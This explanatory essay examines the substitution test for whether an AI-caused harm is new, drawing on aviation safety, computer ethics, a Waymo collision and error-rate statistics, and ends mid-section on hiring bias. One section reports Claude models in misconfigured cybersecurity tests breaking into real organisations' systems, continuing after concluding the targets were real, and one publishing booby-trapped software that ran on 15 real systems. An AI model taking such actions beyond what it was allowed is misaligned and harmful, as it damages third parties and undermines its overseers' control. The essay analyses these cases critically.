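# Would a human have made the same error? A test for whether an AI harm is new

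## What the test asks and where it comes from

The substitution test is a way to judge whether a harm caused by an artificial intelligence (AI) system is new. An evaluator puts a human in the system's place, keeps everything else the same, and asks whether the human would have made the same error. The evaluator can also do the reverse, putting an AI system in place of people who now make a decision badly and asking what changes. Accident investigators have used a version of the test on people since the 1990s. Philosophers of computing have argued for even longer about a related question, whether computers create moral problems that could not have arisen without them.

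Suppose a council gives a discount on its local tax to people who live alone. A widow whose son visits at weekends ticks "yes" to the question "Does anyone else stay at this address?" on the claim form. Her claim is still valid, because the council's rules don't count weekend visitors. A clerk who has only the form to go on refuses it. In the next town, a program processes the same form under the same rules and refuses an identical claim.

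Run on the program's refusal, with a human going in for the AI, the test has these steps:

1. Describe the error apart from the harm that followed. Here the program treated a tick in a box as proof that the widow does not live alone.
2. List the circumstances: the information, instructions, time, tools and earlier choices that the program had to work with.
3. Pick the comparator, meaning the human or group of humans who will stand in for the program. A council clerk is the obvious choice here, and a tax lawyer would be an odd one.
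4. Put the comparator into those circumstances and ask whether the same error would occur, and how often.
5. If it would, look for a cause that the human and the program share. If it would not, look for the cause in the difference between them.
6. Either way, ask how many claims each of them would get wrong, and how quickly.

With an AI going in for the human, the order is a little different:

1. Start from a decision that people make badly, and name the errors they make in it.
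2. List the circumstances, as before.
3. Put the AI system in their place.
4. Sort the errors into those that disappear, those that stay and those that nobody made before.

If the first council replaces its clerk with the program, the widow still loses her discount, because the form is the same. The clerk's slips late on Friday afternoons stop, but the program may make a new kind of error. If an applicant ticks "yes", scribbles it out and ticks "no", the program counts the "yes" because it only registers ink in boxes, while almost any human clerk would have understood the scribble.

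This test has no standard name, wording or founding text, so two people who both claim to be applying it may hold different things fixed or have quite different humans in mind. Some people apply it to a single accident, and others to a whole argument. For example, a critic might replace AI with corporations in an argument about catastrophe and check whether the conclusion still looks right. Any list of steps is one reasonable way to write the test down.

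### What follows from a "yes"

People mostly say "a human would have done the same" to defend the AI system, and they use it to support three conclusions of very different strength.

The most modest conclusion is that the AI was not what made the error possible. Even this assumes that the human and the program would go wrong for the same reason. In the widow's case they do, because the form's question is broader than the rule behind it. But if the clerk had refused her because of the form, and the program because of a bug that rejects every surname with an apostrophe, the outcomes would match while the causes were unrelated. Rewriting the form would then help the clerk's applicants, but the program would still refuse anyone named O'Brien.

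The stronger conclusion that the harm is not new also requires assuming that the harm depends only on the sort of error, not on how often or how widely it occurs. An error is *new in kind* if humans in that position never or almost never make it, as with the scribbled-out tick. A familiar error is *new in scale* if it does more harm because a machine makes it more often, faster or in many places at once. The widow's refusal is old in kind, but it may be new in scale if one program now handles the forms of forty councils. A "yes" rules out newness in kind but does not rule out newness in scale, because the swap replaces one decision-maker with another, one case at a time.

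A difference in extent can matter morally even when the act is old. Lecture notes from the University of Warwick contrast two examples. Defaming someone online is much like defaming them in a newspaper, and the law may need some adapting without any new ethical issue arising. People have also long tried to find out about someone they have just met, but a computer makes the search so much more thorough that it can change how we should judge it morally.

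The conclusion that people usually want is that no new response is needed, and it takes the most extra support. Someone who draws it has to add that the existing response to the old harm is good enough, and also that it still works when a program makes the error. A "yes" supplies neither premise. Clerks have refused valid claims for as long as there have been claims, and a household that cannot pay its rent is no better off for the precedent. An old harm can be a grave one that nobody ever got round to fixing. The existing remedy may also have depended on the clerk, who could pick up the telephone when the widow complained. (Whether it is fair to demand more of the program than of the clerk, the dispute over double standards, is a separate matter.)

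### The peer substitution test

The older test comes from aviation, where it was meant to decide whom to blame. Neil Johnston proposed it in 1995 in an article on whether blame and punishment have any role in managing risk. Imibo's safety-training page *Consequences 2* describes him as a human factors specialist and an Aer Lingus training captain. James Reason (1997) took up the test in *Engineering a Safety Culture* and made it widely known. We can call it the peer substitution test because it substitutes a colleague for the person who made the error.

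The investigator starts with an accident in which a particular person did something unsafe, then imagines replacing that person with someone from the same line of work who has comparable qualifications and experience. The events stay the same, as does the way they looked at the time to the people involved, which is meant to keep out hindsight. *Punishing People or Learning*, a text on the US Federal Aviation Administration's safety site, lists tools, training, teammates, time pressure and economic constraints among the circumstances that can be included. The investigator then asks whether the substitute is likely to have behaved any differently. If the answer is "probably not", Johnston held, "apportioning blame has no material role to play", except to hide faults in the system and to blame one of the victims.

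Reason words the question in two other ways. In one, the investigator asks the person's colleagues whether they could be sure that they would not have done the same. In the other, a "jury" of peers decides whether some equally competent and well-motivated person could make the same kind of error, or already has. Suppose one technician in ten would have made the error. Under Johnston's wording, the test does not protect the technician from blame, because a replacement would probably have acted differently. Under both of Reason's wordings it does, because hardly any colleague could be *sure* of avoiding the error, and somebody clearly could have made it. Anyone who applies the test to AI should decide early whether "would have made the same error" means usually, sometimes or conceivably.

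Reason meant the test to be one step in a decision tree for unsafe acts, after the questions about sabotage, drugs and the knowing violation of workable procedures. If a peer could have made the same error, it is probably blameless, though a person with a history of such errors may need retraining or a different job. If a peer could not have made it, the next question is whether the organisation selected or trained the person badly. Negligence becomes a possibility only if it did not. Reason estimates from experience that perhaps 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts fall on the blameless side of the tree.

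His example of someone who fails the test is the technician whose faulty wiring in a signal box contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster. A properly trained colleague would not have wired it that way. But the technician was largely self-taught and had picked up bad habits without adequate supervision, and the inquiry found him hardworking and keen to do the job well. The problem lay in the system that had put him there, so answering "no" does not settle who is to blame either.

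Reason (2000), in *Human error*, a short article for doctors, gives the clearest account of what a "yes" implies for action. He argues that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns, and that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors whoever is present. He compares unsafe acts to mosquitoes, which can be swatted one by one but keep coming, so the better remedy is to build defences and drain the swamp. The swamp stands for latent conditions, such as understaffing, unworkable procedures or alarms that nobody trusts, which result from earlier decisions by designers and managers. On this view, finding that a clerk's colleagues would have made the same error takes the blame off the clerk and gives the council a reason to start repairs, such as rewriting a form. That conflicts with using "a human would have done it too" as a reason for leaving things alone.

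### When the replacement is of a different kind

Patient-safety researchers now take much the same view of error. *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, a study of health workers, attributes most errors to the interaction between human limitations and working conditions. This helps explain why the peer test works. A colleague has roughly the same limitations, including similar memory, training and tiredness at the end of a shift. If the colleague errs too, the cause is probably the conditions rather than the first person's quirks. When the test substitutes a human for a program, the conditions stay the same, but the limitations change along with everything else about the decision-maker.

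A "yes" between a clerk and a program can be better evidence that the circumstances were at fault than a "yes" among colleagues, because two very different decision-makers made the same mistake. It can also be a coincidence, as with the apostrophe, and the less alike the two are, the harder it is to assume a shared cause. A "no" among colleagues at least raises the possibility that somebody was careless, but between a clerk and a program it may reflect only that they are different sorts of thing. The follow-up question about training still applies fairly well, because a program has whatever habits its makers left it with. If they never showed it a form with a correction on it, the Clapham technician is a fair precedent.

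The jury is harder to replace when the AI is substituted for the clerk. Clerks can say what they would have done with the widow's form, though their answers will be partly self-flattering. No clerk has experience of being the program, so intuition is a poor guide to what it would do. However, a council can run the program on the same form a thousand times and count the refusals, which it can't do with a clerk, who would remember the form by the second try.

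The purpose has also changed. Johnston wanted to know whether to discipline someone. Nobody disciplines a program, and the AI version is used to judge whether a harm is new. A "yes" means it isn't, but whoever wrote the form, built the program or decided to rely on it is still to blame.

### The uniqueness debate in computer ethics

Computer ethics had its own long argument about whether its problems are new. Walter Maner's *Is Computer Ethics Unique?* (1999), a revision of his 1996 paper, defends two versions of the claim that they are. The weaker version is that computers transform certain moral issues so much that the altered issues deserve study by themselves. The stronger version is that computers create moral issues that come up nowhere else. Maner thinks the weaker version is enough to justify the field, but he spends most of his effort on the stronger one. He also no longer gives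 special status to problems that computers merely aggravate, which would seem to exclude many harms that are new only in scale.

Maner considers an issue unique if it essentially involves computing, exploits some property that only computers have, and would not have arisen without computing. As evidence of uniqueness, he points to the failure to find a similar case that involves some other machine and from which moral judgements carry over easily.

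Maner's simplest example is a hospital computer system in Washington, D.C. It stored the date as the number of days since January 1, 1900, in a unit of memory that could not hold a number above 32,767. On September 19, 1989, the count reached 32,768, the system collapsed, and the staff had to work by hand for a long time. Maner rejects the comparison to a car's odometer, which also runs out of digits and rolls over to zero, because the car's engine and brakes keep working when it does. He thinks no machine other than a computer fails so completely from so small a cause.

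That conclusion seems hasty. In many cars, a worn timing belt can snap and wreck the engine, yet most people can easily decide what an owner who skipped the service is answerable for. More importantly, he only compares the machine with other machines, while the substitution test replaces it with a person. A clerk keeping a tally in a ledger would have written 32,768 after 32,767, so the collapse is new in kind by that test, whatever one makes of the odometer comparison. The programmer who left too little room for the date, however, made an ordinary human mistake about how long things last.

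Another of Maner's examples shows how a difference in scale can become a difference in kind. In September 1986 the Dow Jones index fell 86.61 points in a day, and many analysts believed that computer-assisted arbitrage had sped up the fall. Arbitrage here means profiting from brief gaps between the price of shares and the price of contracts to buy them later. The arithmetic is elementary, as he grants, and anyone could do it on a scratch pad, but the prices would move before they finished. Speed alone therefore lets a computer make trades that a person can't.

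Kenneth Himma's *Foundational issues in information ethics* (2007) distinguishes four readings of the uniqueness claim. The most extreme is that some acts involving computers have moral qualities beyond the familiar ones such as obligatory, permissible and good, and Himma dismisses it almost immediately. Another is that existing ethical theories do not cover certain problems, so that even a perfectly intelligent observer could not use them to resolve those problems. A third is that computers may have morally important features that no other non-living artefact has. The last, which Himma connects with Maner, is only that we lack the analogies that normally help us to apply our principles. Those principles may still cover the case perfectly well, so a failure to find an analogy may reflect the limits of the people searching more than the nature of the problem.

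Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, find none of Maner's cases uncontroversially unique. They would be surprised if any important moral issue belonged to one field alone, and add that a unique topic would not automatically create a unique discipline.

Deborah Johnson takes a middle position in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*. She treats these issues as new species of traditional moral issues. The genus, such as privacy, harm or property, is familiar, but the computer adds a feature that makes the old rules awkward to apply, so she thinks people cannot simply carry them over. For example, how much privacy an email deserves depends on whether it is more like a postcard, a letter or a telephone call, and somebody has to choose. She also argues that assuming old norms always fit means assuming they were ideal to begin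 with. Her warning applies to the second direction of the test, which starts from a decision that people already make badly.

Johnson also separates possibilities that computers create from those they only enhance. One person working alone can now disrupt thousands of lives by releasing a computer virus, which was inconceivable before. A shop could always have kept a record of every sale, at great trouble and expense, but a computer does it instantly. This distinction is close to the one between new in kind and new in scale, although Johnson is writing about what people can do with computers, not about errors that machines make. Floridi and Sanders object that the image of species obscures the real disagreement, since a new species may differ from its ancestors a little or enormously. They have a point, because calling the program's refusal a new species of an old wrong leaves open how far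 the old remedies apply, which one has to work out case by case.

In the abstract of *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, Maner writes that some issues are unique "because they inherit the unique properties of the technology". The philosopher Herman Tavani argues that this does not follow, according to McKinlay's (2017) summary for students in *Introduction to Cyberethics*. In his view, a technology can have unique features and give rise to moral problems without any of those problems being new as *moral* problems. McKinlay discusses a girl who took her own life after an older person, posting under a false identity, abused her on the social network MySpace. The network made the abuse easy and the abuser hard to trace, but some would say that the wrong was the same as in any other bullying.

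Similarly, when the answer to the substitution test is "no", the harm may still be an old one. The program that counted the scribbled-out tick made an error that almost no clerk would make. But the applicant it refused is paying tax she does not owe, and people have long known how to object to that.

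## Holding the circumstances fixed

Before asking whether a clerk would have made the same error with the widow's form, we have to decide what the clerk has to work with. A clerk who has only the form would refuse the claim, as the program did. A clerk with a telephone and ten spare minutes might call the widow, hear about the son who visits at weekends, and approve it. Someone applying the test can therefore get the answer they want by choosing whether the clerk has a telephone.

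Whether the clerk in the comparison should have a telephone depends on why the program had none. If the council gives nobody time to make calls, the clerk shouldn't have a telephone either. But if its clerks ring applicants every day and the council never built anything similar into the program, taking away the clerk's telephone removes from the comparison the difference that caused the refusal.

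The human gets the same instructions as the program, word for word, even if they are bad. If the council told the program to refuse every "yes" but tells its clerks to use their judgement, a clerk who approves the claim shows the effect of different instructions and hardly anything about how clerks differ from programs. The human also gets the information as it stood at the time, without anything that came out later, but brings general knowledge that nobody can remove, such as that grown-up sons visit their mothers. Time is harder to match, because the program spends a fraction of a second on a form and a clerk given that long could only guess. It makes sense to give her the usual few minutes unless something outside the program imposed the hurry, as often happens on a road.

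Earlier choices are the hardest circumstances to handle. Other people made some of them, such as the wording of a form or the speed limit on a street, and those stay fixed for the human in the comparison. But the AI may also have made choices before things went wrong. If those stay fixed too, the test can't show whether a human would have made the same ones. The later the human takes over, the more of the AI's choices stay fixed.

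### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts, published in March by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The taxi was empty, having just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school. It turned left and drove north at 17 mph, past five cars queuing in the opposite direction. The girl got out of the fifth car on the side away from the taxi, went around the front of that car, and hurried into the road from behind a large SUV. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet before that point. She reported minor injuries.

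In *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, Waymo says its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo then ran a version of the substitution test, using a model of human drivers that it describes as peer-reviewed. It said a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph, and presented the difference as a demonstration of the car's safety benefit.

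The human driver in Waymo's comparison seems to take over when the child appears. By then the car is already going 17 mph and the child is a few metres away, so the human can only react and brake, which the computer unsurprisingly does better.

The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that a careful and competent driver would have slowed down before the child came into view, knowing that children run out from between cars at school drop-off. Waymo appears to be using a kind of model that measures how a driver responds to a visible hazard. Koopman calls such models useful, but they leave out whether the driver should have been more cautious beforehand. In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, he also suggests that a careful driver might have taken a different route.

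The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, also started earlier than Waymo did. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car showed "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians about. The investigation also covers how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, whether they keep to the speed limits, and what the car did after the impact.

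### What an earlier start changes

A simplified calculation gives an idea of how much the starting moment matters. It does not come from Waymo or from either agency. It treats the child as a fixed obstacle and assumes that human and car both brake at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The distance that a driver needs to stop is then

distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

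where the first part is the distance covered before the brakes come on, and the second is the distance covered while braking.

We can work backwards from Waymo's figure to find how far away the child was. Slowing from 17 mph (7.6 m/s) to 14 mph (6.26 m/s) takes about 1.33 m of braking. So if an attentive human at 17 mph hits her at 14 mph, the gap when she appeared was 7.6 × reaction time + 1.33 m. Now let the same human approach at 10 mph (4.47 m/s). Stopping takes 4.47 × reaction time + 1.43 m, which is less than the gap for any reaction time above about 0.03 seconds. Nobody reacts anywhere near that fast, so at 10 mph the human always stops short. (Slow reactions seem to help here only because the gap comes from the crash itself. The slower the driver, the further away the child must have been for the impact to happen at 14 mph.)

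We can calculate some other speeds by assuming that the human takes one second to start braking. The gap is then about 8.9 m, and Waymo's car must have started braking after about 0.7 seconds to slow to 6 mph.

| Approach speed | Attentive human, braking after 1 second | Waymo's car, braking after 0.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | hits at 25 mph | hits at about 23 mph |
| 17 mph | hits at 14 mph | hits at 6 mph |
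| 15 mph | hits at about 8 mph | stops about 1 m short |
| 10 mph | stops about 3 m short | stops about 4 m short |

The car does better than the human at every speed, which supports Waymo's claim about its braking. But the human at 10 mph also does better than the car did at 17 mph, and reacting three-tenths of a second faster helps less than approaching a few miles an hour slower. In this model, the car would have stopped in time at 15 mph, the limit in the zone that ended 40 feet earlier. It would have had only one metre to spare, though, and the model is too rough for that margin to be reliable.

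The verdict therefore depends on when the human takes over. A human who takes over when the child appears also hits her, and harder. A human who takes over a block earlier and slows to 10 mph avoids the collision.

Starting the comparison earlier doesn't automatically favour the human, though. Billy Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, points out in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit and many people in school zones do not. On the assumptions above, even a driver doing a legal 25 mph would have hit the girl before braking. The result therefore also depends on whether the human in the comparison is an average, an attentive or a careful driver. But a careful driver who takes over at 17 mph, with the child already in the road, can do no better than an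 attentive one, because by then it is too late to be careful.

### How far back to go

If the human can take over earlier, someone has to decide how much earlier. Almost any crash can be avoided by going back far enough, sometimes for reasons that have nothing to do with careful driving. For example, a driver who had stopped to tie a shoelace would have reached the spot after the girl had crossed. The calculation therefore keeps the gap the same at every speed, even though a slower car would really have been somewhere else when she ran out. Koopman's suggestion of another route is more serious, but it tests whether to drive past the school at all, which is a different decision.

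Hindsight is also a problem, and Johnston's original test tried to avoid it by keeping events as they looked at the time. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), a newsletter essay by a supporter of self-driving cars, takes seriously the objection that if critics can decide after each crash how cautious the car should have been, every crash will prove that it wasn't cautious enough, and no system will ever pass. The essay concludes that the objection has little force in Santa Monica, because any experienced driver recognises drop-off time, a crossing guard, double-parked vehicles and visible children beforehand.

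One workable rule is to have the human take over at the first sign of danger that a driver could have acted on without hindsight. In this case, that is no later than the turn away from the school, since the car had just let a passenger out at the door. Waymo's figure is decent evidence that its car brakes sooner than an attentive human. If the worry were slow detection or bad brakes, it would be right to start the comparison when the child appeared. But we can't tell from the figure whether a human who had driven the whole street would have hit her.

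Even the list of signs may change. In its opening document, NHTSA reported that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB later reported that the SUV was waiting in a queue at a stop sign. Drivers outside a school expect children to climb out of double-parked cars, perhaps a little more than out of cars in a queue.

It is also unclear how cautious the car already was. It was travelling at 17 mph, 8 mph below the limit, which may have been a deliberate response to the school or just its speed so soon after a turn. NHTSA has asked Waymo how its cars determine the limit in a school zone and how they detect groups of children. It also asked for video starting 30 seconds before contact. At a steady 17 mph, a car covers about 230 metres in that time, so the recording probably includes the turn. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

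When the NTSB released its preliminary facts on 3 March 2026, it described all aspects of the crash as still under investigation. NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding. (The recall query in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) is a separate matter.)

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

If the AI was given a false instruction, the human in the comparison has to be given it too, along with the AI's other circumstances. On 30 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which this happened, which the company found when it reviewed 141,006 test runs.

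The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a participant has to break into another machine on a practice network and retrieve hidden information. In the briefing, the models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, and they were given no limits on where they could look. But the machines were connected to the internet, because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using, had misunderstood each other.

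A human tester given the same briefing and the same machine would probably have done much the same as the models up to the first contact with a real system. Breaking in was the assignment, and a convincing company website would not have been much of a warning because, as Anthropic notes, practice networks commonly include realistic details. A cautious professional might have asked at the start which systems were in scope, but Anthropic's account doesn't mention anyone the models could have asked during a run. Like the clerk with the telephone, a human tester who could call a supervisor would have an advantage that the models lacked.

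So it looks like a human would have made the first error too, and the likely cause is the set-up. Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly stated what was in and out of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

It is harder to say that a human would have done the same in what came next, because the evidence against the briefing kept growing. A human tester would have started with the same briefing but could have stopped believing it.

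Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, came across a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs of this test, the model eventually concluded in its written reasoning that the system was real. It did not stop in any of them, and in two it then supposed that the real company must be part of the exercise. A human tester should have stopped by that point, because the attack was acceptable only on the briefing's promise that nothing real was within reach, and the tester would now know that the promise was false. Whether a human would have stopped is less certain, since people who badly want to finish a task can also persuade themselves that someone must have given permission. If a human would have continued too, the error would not be new, but it would be no more excusable.

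Claude Mythos 5 had more warnings. It needed an account to publish booby-trapped software on a public registry, and it went through a long series of detours to get one, including failed attempts to find money. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise. That seems right, because a tester trying to raise money from strangers to complete a simulation would have plenty of time to question whether it was still a simulation. The software stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

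Early in the same run, the model had written in its reasoning that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the date on the systems was 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had staged them. A human tester would know what year it was. One could hold this circumstance fixed too by imagining a tester who has lost track of the date, but that person would probably be unfit for the job. The model's confusion presumably came from its training on older text, which makes it a property of the model rather than of the situation, so the comparison shouldn't assume that the human shares it.

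As in the driving example, it matters when the human takes over. If the human takes over after the model has concluded that everything is staged, and has to accept that conclusion, the rest of the run looks almost sensible. For instance, when automated scanners began to install the software, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise. If the human starts with only the briefing, the first thing to examine is the conclusion itself, because it was the model's own earlier choice, much as the speed of 17 mph was the car's.

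The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later found that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, and stopped without being told to. Nine thousand targets seems like too many for a sealed practice network, so a human might well have become suspicious sooner. Anthropic also says it would have preferred the model not to go as far as it did.

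One comparison per incident is therefore not enough. It makes more sense to put the human in the AI's place at the start and again at each point where new evidence arrived, because the answer can change from "yes" to "no".

All of this rests on Anthropic's own account. The company considers the incidents closer to a failure of the test set-up than a failure of alignment (roughly, giving a model the right goals). It has an obvious interest in that reading, although it does criticise how far Mythos 5 went. At the time of the disclosure, it was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. It also warns against reading much into the fact that only the newest model stopped, because the three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

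The human side of the comparison is even weaker, because it is an educated guess. Researchers could improve on it by giving professional testers the same faulty briefing in a realistic but properly sealed environment and recording at which sign each one stops.

### What to write down before running the comparison

It is harder to bend the circumstances towards a favourite answer if they are on paper before the comparison starts. The list should include:

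- **The decision under test.** Whether the car braked fast enough and whether it approached slowly enough need separate comparisons.
- **The moment when the human takes over,** and the sign available at that moment that justifies choosing it.
- **The AI's own earlier choices.** The human should not inherit these unless the comparison is only about what happened afterwards.
- **The instructions,** word for word, with a note of anything in them that was false or missing.
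- **The information available at the time,** and anything that a human would know anyway, such as the date.
- **The time and tools,** including whether there was anybody to ask.
- **The signs at which a human ought to slow down or stop.** It is best to settle these before reading what the AI did.
- **Any facts still in dispute,** such as whether the SUV was double-parked, and whether the answer depends on them.
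- **A second starting moment.** If it reverses the verdict, report both verdicts.

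## Choosing the human to compare with and measuring how often they err

After fixing the circumstances, the evaluator must still choose which human to compare with, and in the Santa Monica case that choice could change the test's result. The choice depends on what the evaluator wants to find out.

| Human in the AI's place | Question that the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| The average person who does this task now | Would errors become rarer if the AI took over the task everywhere? |
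| An attentive person | Would paying attention have been enough to avoid the harm? |
| A careful and competent professional | Did the AI meet the standard we expect of people we trust with the job? |
| The person who would otherwise have done this job | Did using the AI here make things better or worse? |
| A person with good tools | Is it better to replace people or to equip them? |

The drivers on the road include people who are drunk, exhausted or reading their messages. They belong in the comparison if the aim is to predict how many people will die once robotaxis replace ordinary traffic. But an average that includes them is a poor standard of conduct, because a driver could be slightly safer than that average and still not be safe enough to hire as a bus driver.

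It can be hard to say who would otherwise have done the job. On a Saturday night, a robotaxi may replace a professional driver, a passenger who has been drinking, or a bus. If a council has a six-month backlog of claims, its program may replace nobody, and the alternative to a hasty refusal is a long wait. It is also easy to forget to compare the program with a person who has tools. A program that makes fewer errors than an unaided clerk may still make more than the same clerk using cheap software that flags every "yes" for a second look.

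British law uses two of these comparators at once. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and road safety in Great Britain should be better than it would have been without them. A fleet that drove like an ordinary sober motorist could achieve the second aim by replacing drunk drivers, yet still miss the first. British criminal law has long used the careful and competent driver as a standard, treating driving below it as careless and driving far below it as dangerous.

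United Nations Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, even specifies this driver's reaction times. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. These numbers make the standard testable, but like Waymo's model in Santa Monica, they leave out any caution before the hazard appears.

### Why "humans do it too" needs a rate

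Some human has made almost every error that a program can make, so "humans do it too" is true whether clerks wrongly refuse one valid claim in 200 and a program refuses one in ten, or the reverse. A useful comparison needs error rates, meaning the number of errors divided by the number of chances to make them. For the widow's error, the chances are valid claims from people who ticked "yes". Including thousands of easy claims would make the error rates of both the clerk and the program misleadingly low.

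Calling an error new in kind also means claiming that the rate at which humans make it is close to zero. Sometimes this is clear without counting, as with the clerk keeping a tally in a ledger. In less obvious cases somebody has to collect data, usually more than people expect.

Suppose a council tries its program on 300 valid claims and it makes no mistakes. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting through 300 independent claims without an error is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent. So a clean record over 300 claims is compatible with one wrongful refusal in every hundred. Dividing three by the number of error-free cases gives roughly the same limit. To show that clerks misread a scribbled-out tick less than once in a thousand times, the council would need them to read about 3,000 such forms without an error.

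Comparing two rates takes even more cases. Suppose clerks get 1 per cent of claims wrong and the program gets 2 per cent wrong. The council wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if the rates are really equal. The number of claims it needs on each side is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98] / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

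where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the accepted risk and the desired chance of detection. With a hundred claims on each side, the council would expect one error against two, which could easily be luck.

It helps to give the clerk and the program the same claims. If the program gets wrong every claim the clerk gets wrong, plus an equal number of others, about 800 shared claims are enough, because only the claims on which they disagree show which is worse. But if their mistakes are independent, the council still needs about 2,300.

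### Robotaxis and human crash rates

Driving produces enough data for such comparisons. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, up to January 2025. The human rates come from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures, matched to the places and road types where Waymo operates. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95 per cent confidence interval, 87 to 99 per cent) and 91 per cent fewer intersection crashes that set off an airbag (76 to 98 per cent). The researchers sorted crashes into eleven types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study also found 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes and 85 per cent fewer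 suspected serious injuries.

A percentage reduction doesn't show how many crashes it is based on. In preliminary figures for Waymo's first 7.14 million driverless miles, its cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. That rate is 85 per cent lower, but it is based on about three crashes, where the human rate would have produced twenty. If we treat the crashes as independent, a count of three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.2 per million miles. Even the top of that range is less than half the human rate. The early figures were therefore decent evidence that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but much weaker evidence of how many fewer.

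Deaths are too rare for this. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so average driving over 56.7 million miles would produce less than one death. Pulse 2.0's *Waymo* repeats the company's own figures for 170 million miles. Even if nobody had died in a crash over that distance, by the shortcut above, the true rate could still be as high as 1.8 per 100 million miles, which is above the human average.

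The choice of comparator also limits what we can conclude from these rates. In CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), Waymo claims that its cars are already making roads safer where they operate. That claim depends on how the cars compare with the drivers they replace, but Waymo's data compare them with drivers in general. A passenger who would otherwise have hired a sober professional driver gains less safety than the data suggest, and one who would have stayed at home gains none.

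The figures also don't establish that Waymo's cars match a careful and competent driver. Such drivers crash less often than average, but how much less is hard to say because nobody records how many miles they drive. Part of the gap between Waymo's cars and human drivers may also come from the vehicles. The average car on American roads is more than twelve years old, and many old cars have no automatic emergency braking. Comparing Waymo's cars with new cars driven by people would show how much of the benefit is available without replacing the driver.

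Still, a 96 per cent reduction is far too large for a somewhat generous benchmark to explain. There is good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than average drivers on comparable roads, but that evidence is of little use in judging any single crash.

### What human records leave out

Data on human error often comes from records kept for another purpose. NHTSA has estimated that American police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes and more than half of crashes that only damage property. But robotaxi companies have to report many crashes that two human drivers would settle between themselves. Unless researchers correct for this difference, human drivers look safer than they are.

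The same thing can happen at the council. Suppose a clerk decides 1,000 claims, approving 800 and refusing 200. Auditors check the approvals and find 16 mistakes. Forty of the refused claims were also valid, but only five of those applicants appealed. The records therefore show 21 errors, although the clerk made 56. The council then tries a program on a similar set of 1,000 claims, has an expert check every decision, and finds 40 errors. Judged against the clerk's records, the program seems to make almost twice as many errors, when it actually made fewer.

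Sometimes nobody can check whether a refusal was a mistake. A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it lends to them, and an employer learns how someone performs only if it hires them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcomes ("labels") exist only for the cases that a human approved. If an AI would have hired somebody whom the recruiter turned away, there is no outcome to show whether the AI was right.

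Scoring the AI only on people who were hired can make it look more accurate than it is. Applicants hired despite thin CVs may have been unusually impressive in person. An AI that rated thin CVs highly would score well on this group but could do badly on other applicants with thin CVs. It is better to give the human and the AI the same new cases and find out what happened to everyone, including those they rejected.

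### Comparing bias in hiring

Researchers have studied hiring bias in both people and AI systems, but the quality of their comparisons varies widely. They usually test employers by sending fictitious applications with randomly assigned names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 such applications to 108 large companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points, while the average difference between men and women was not statistically significant.

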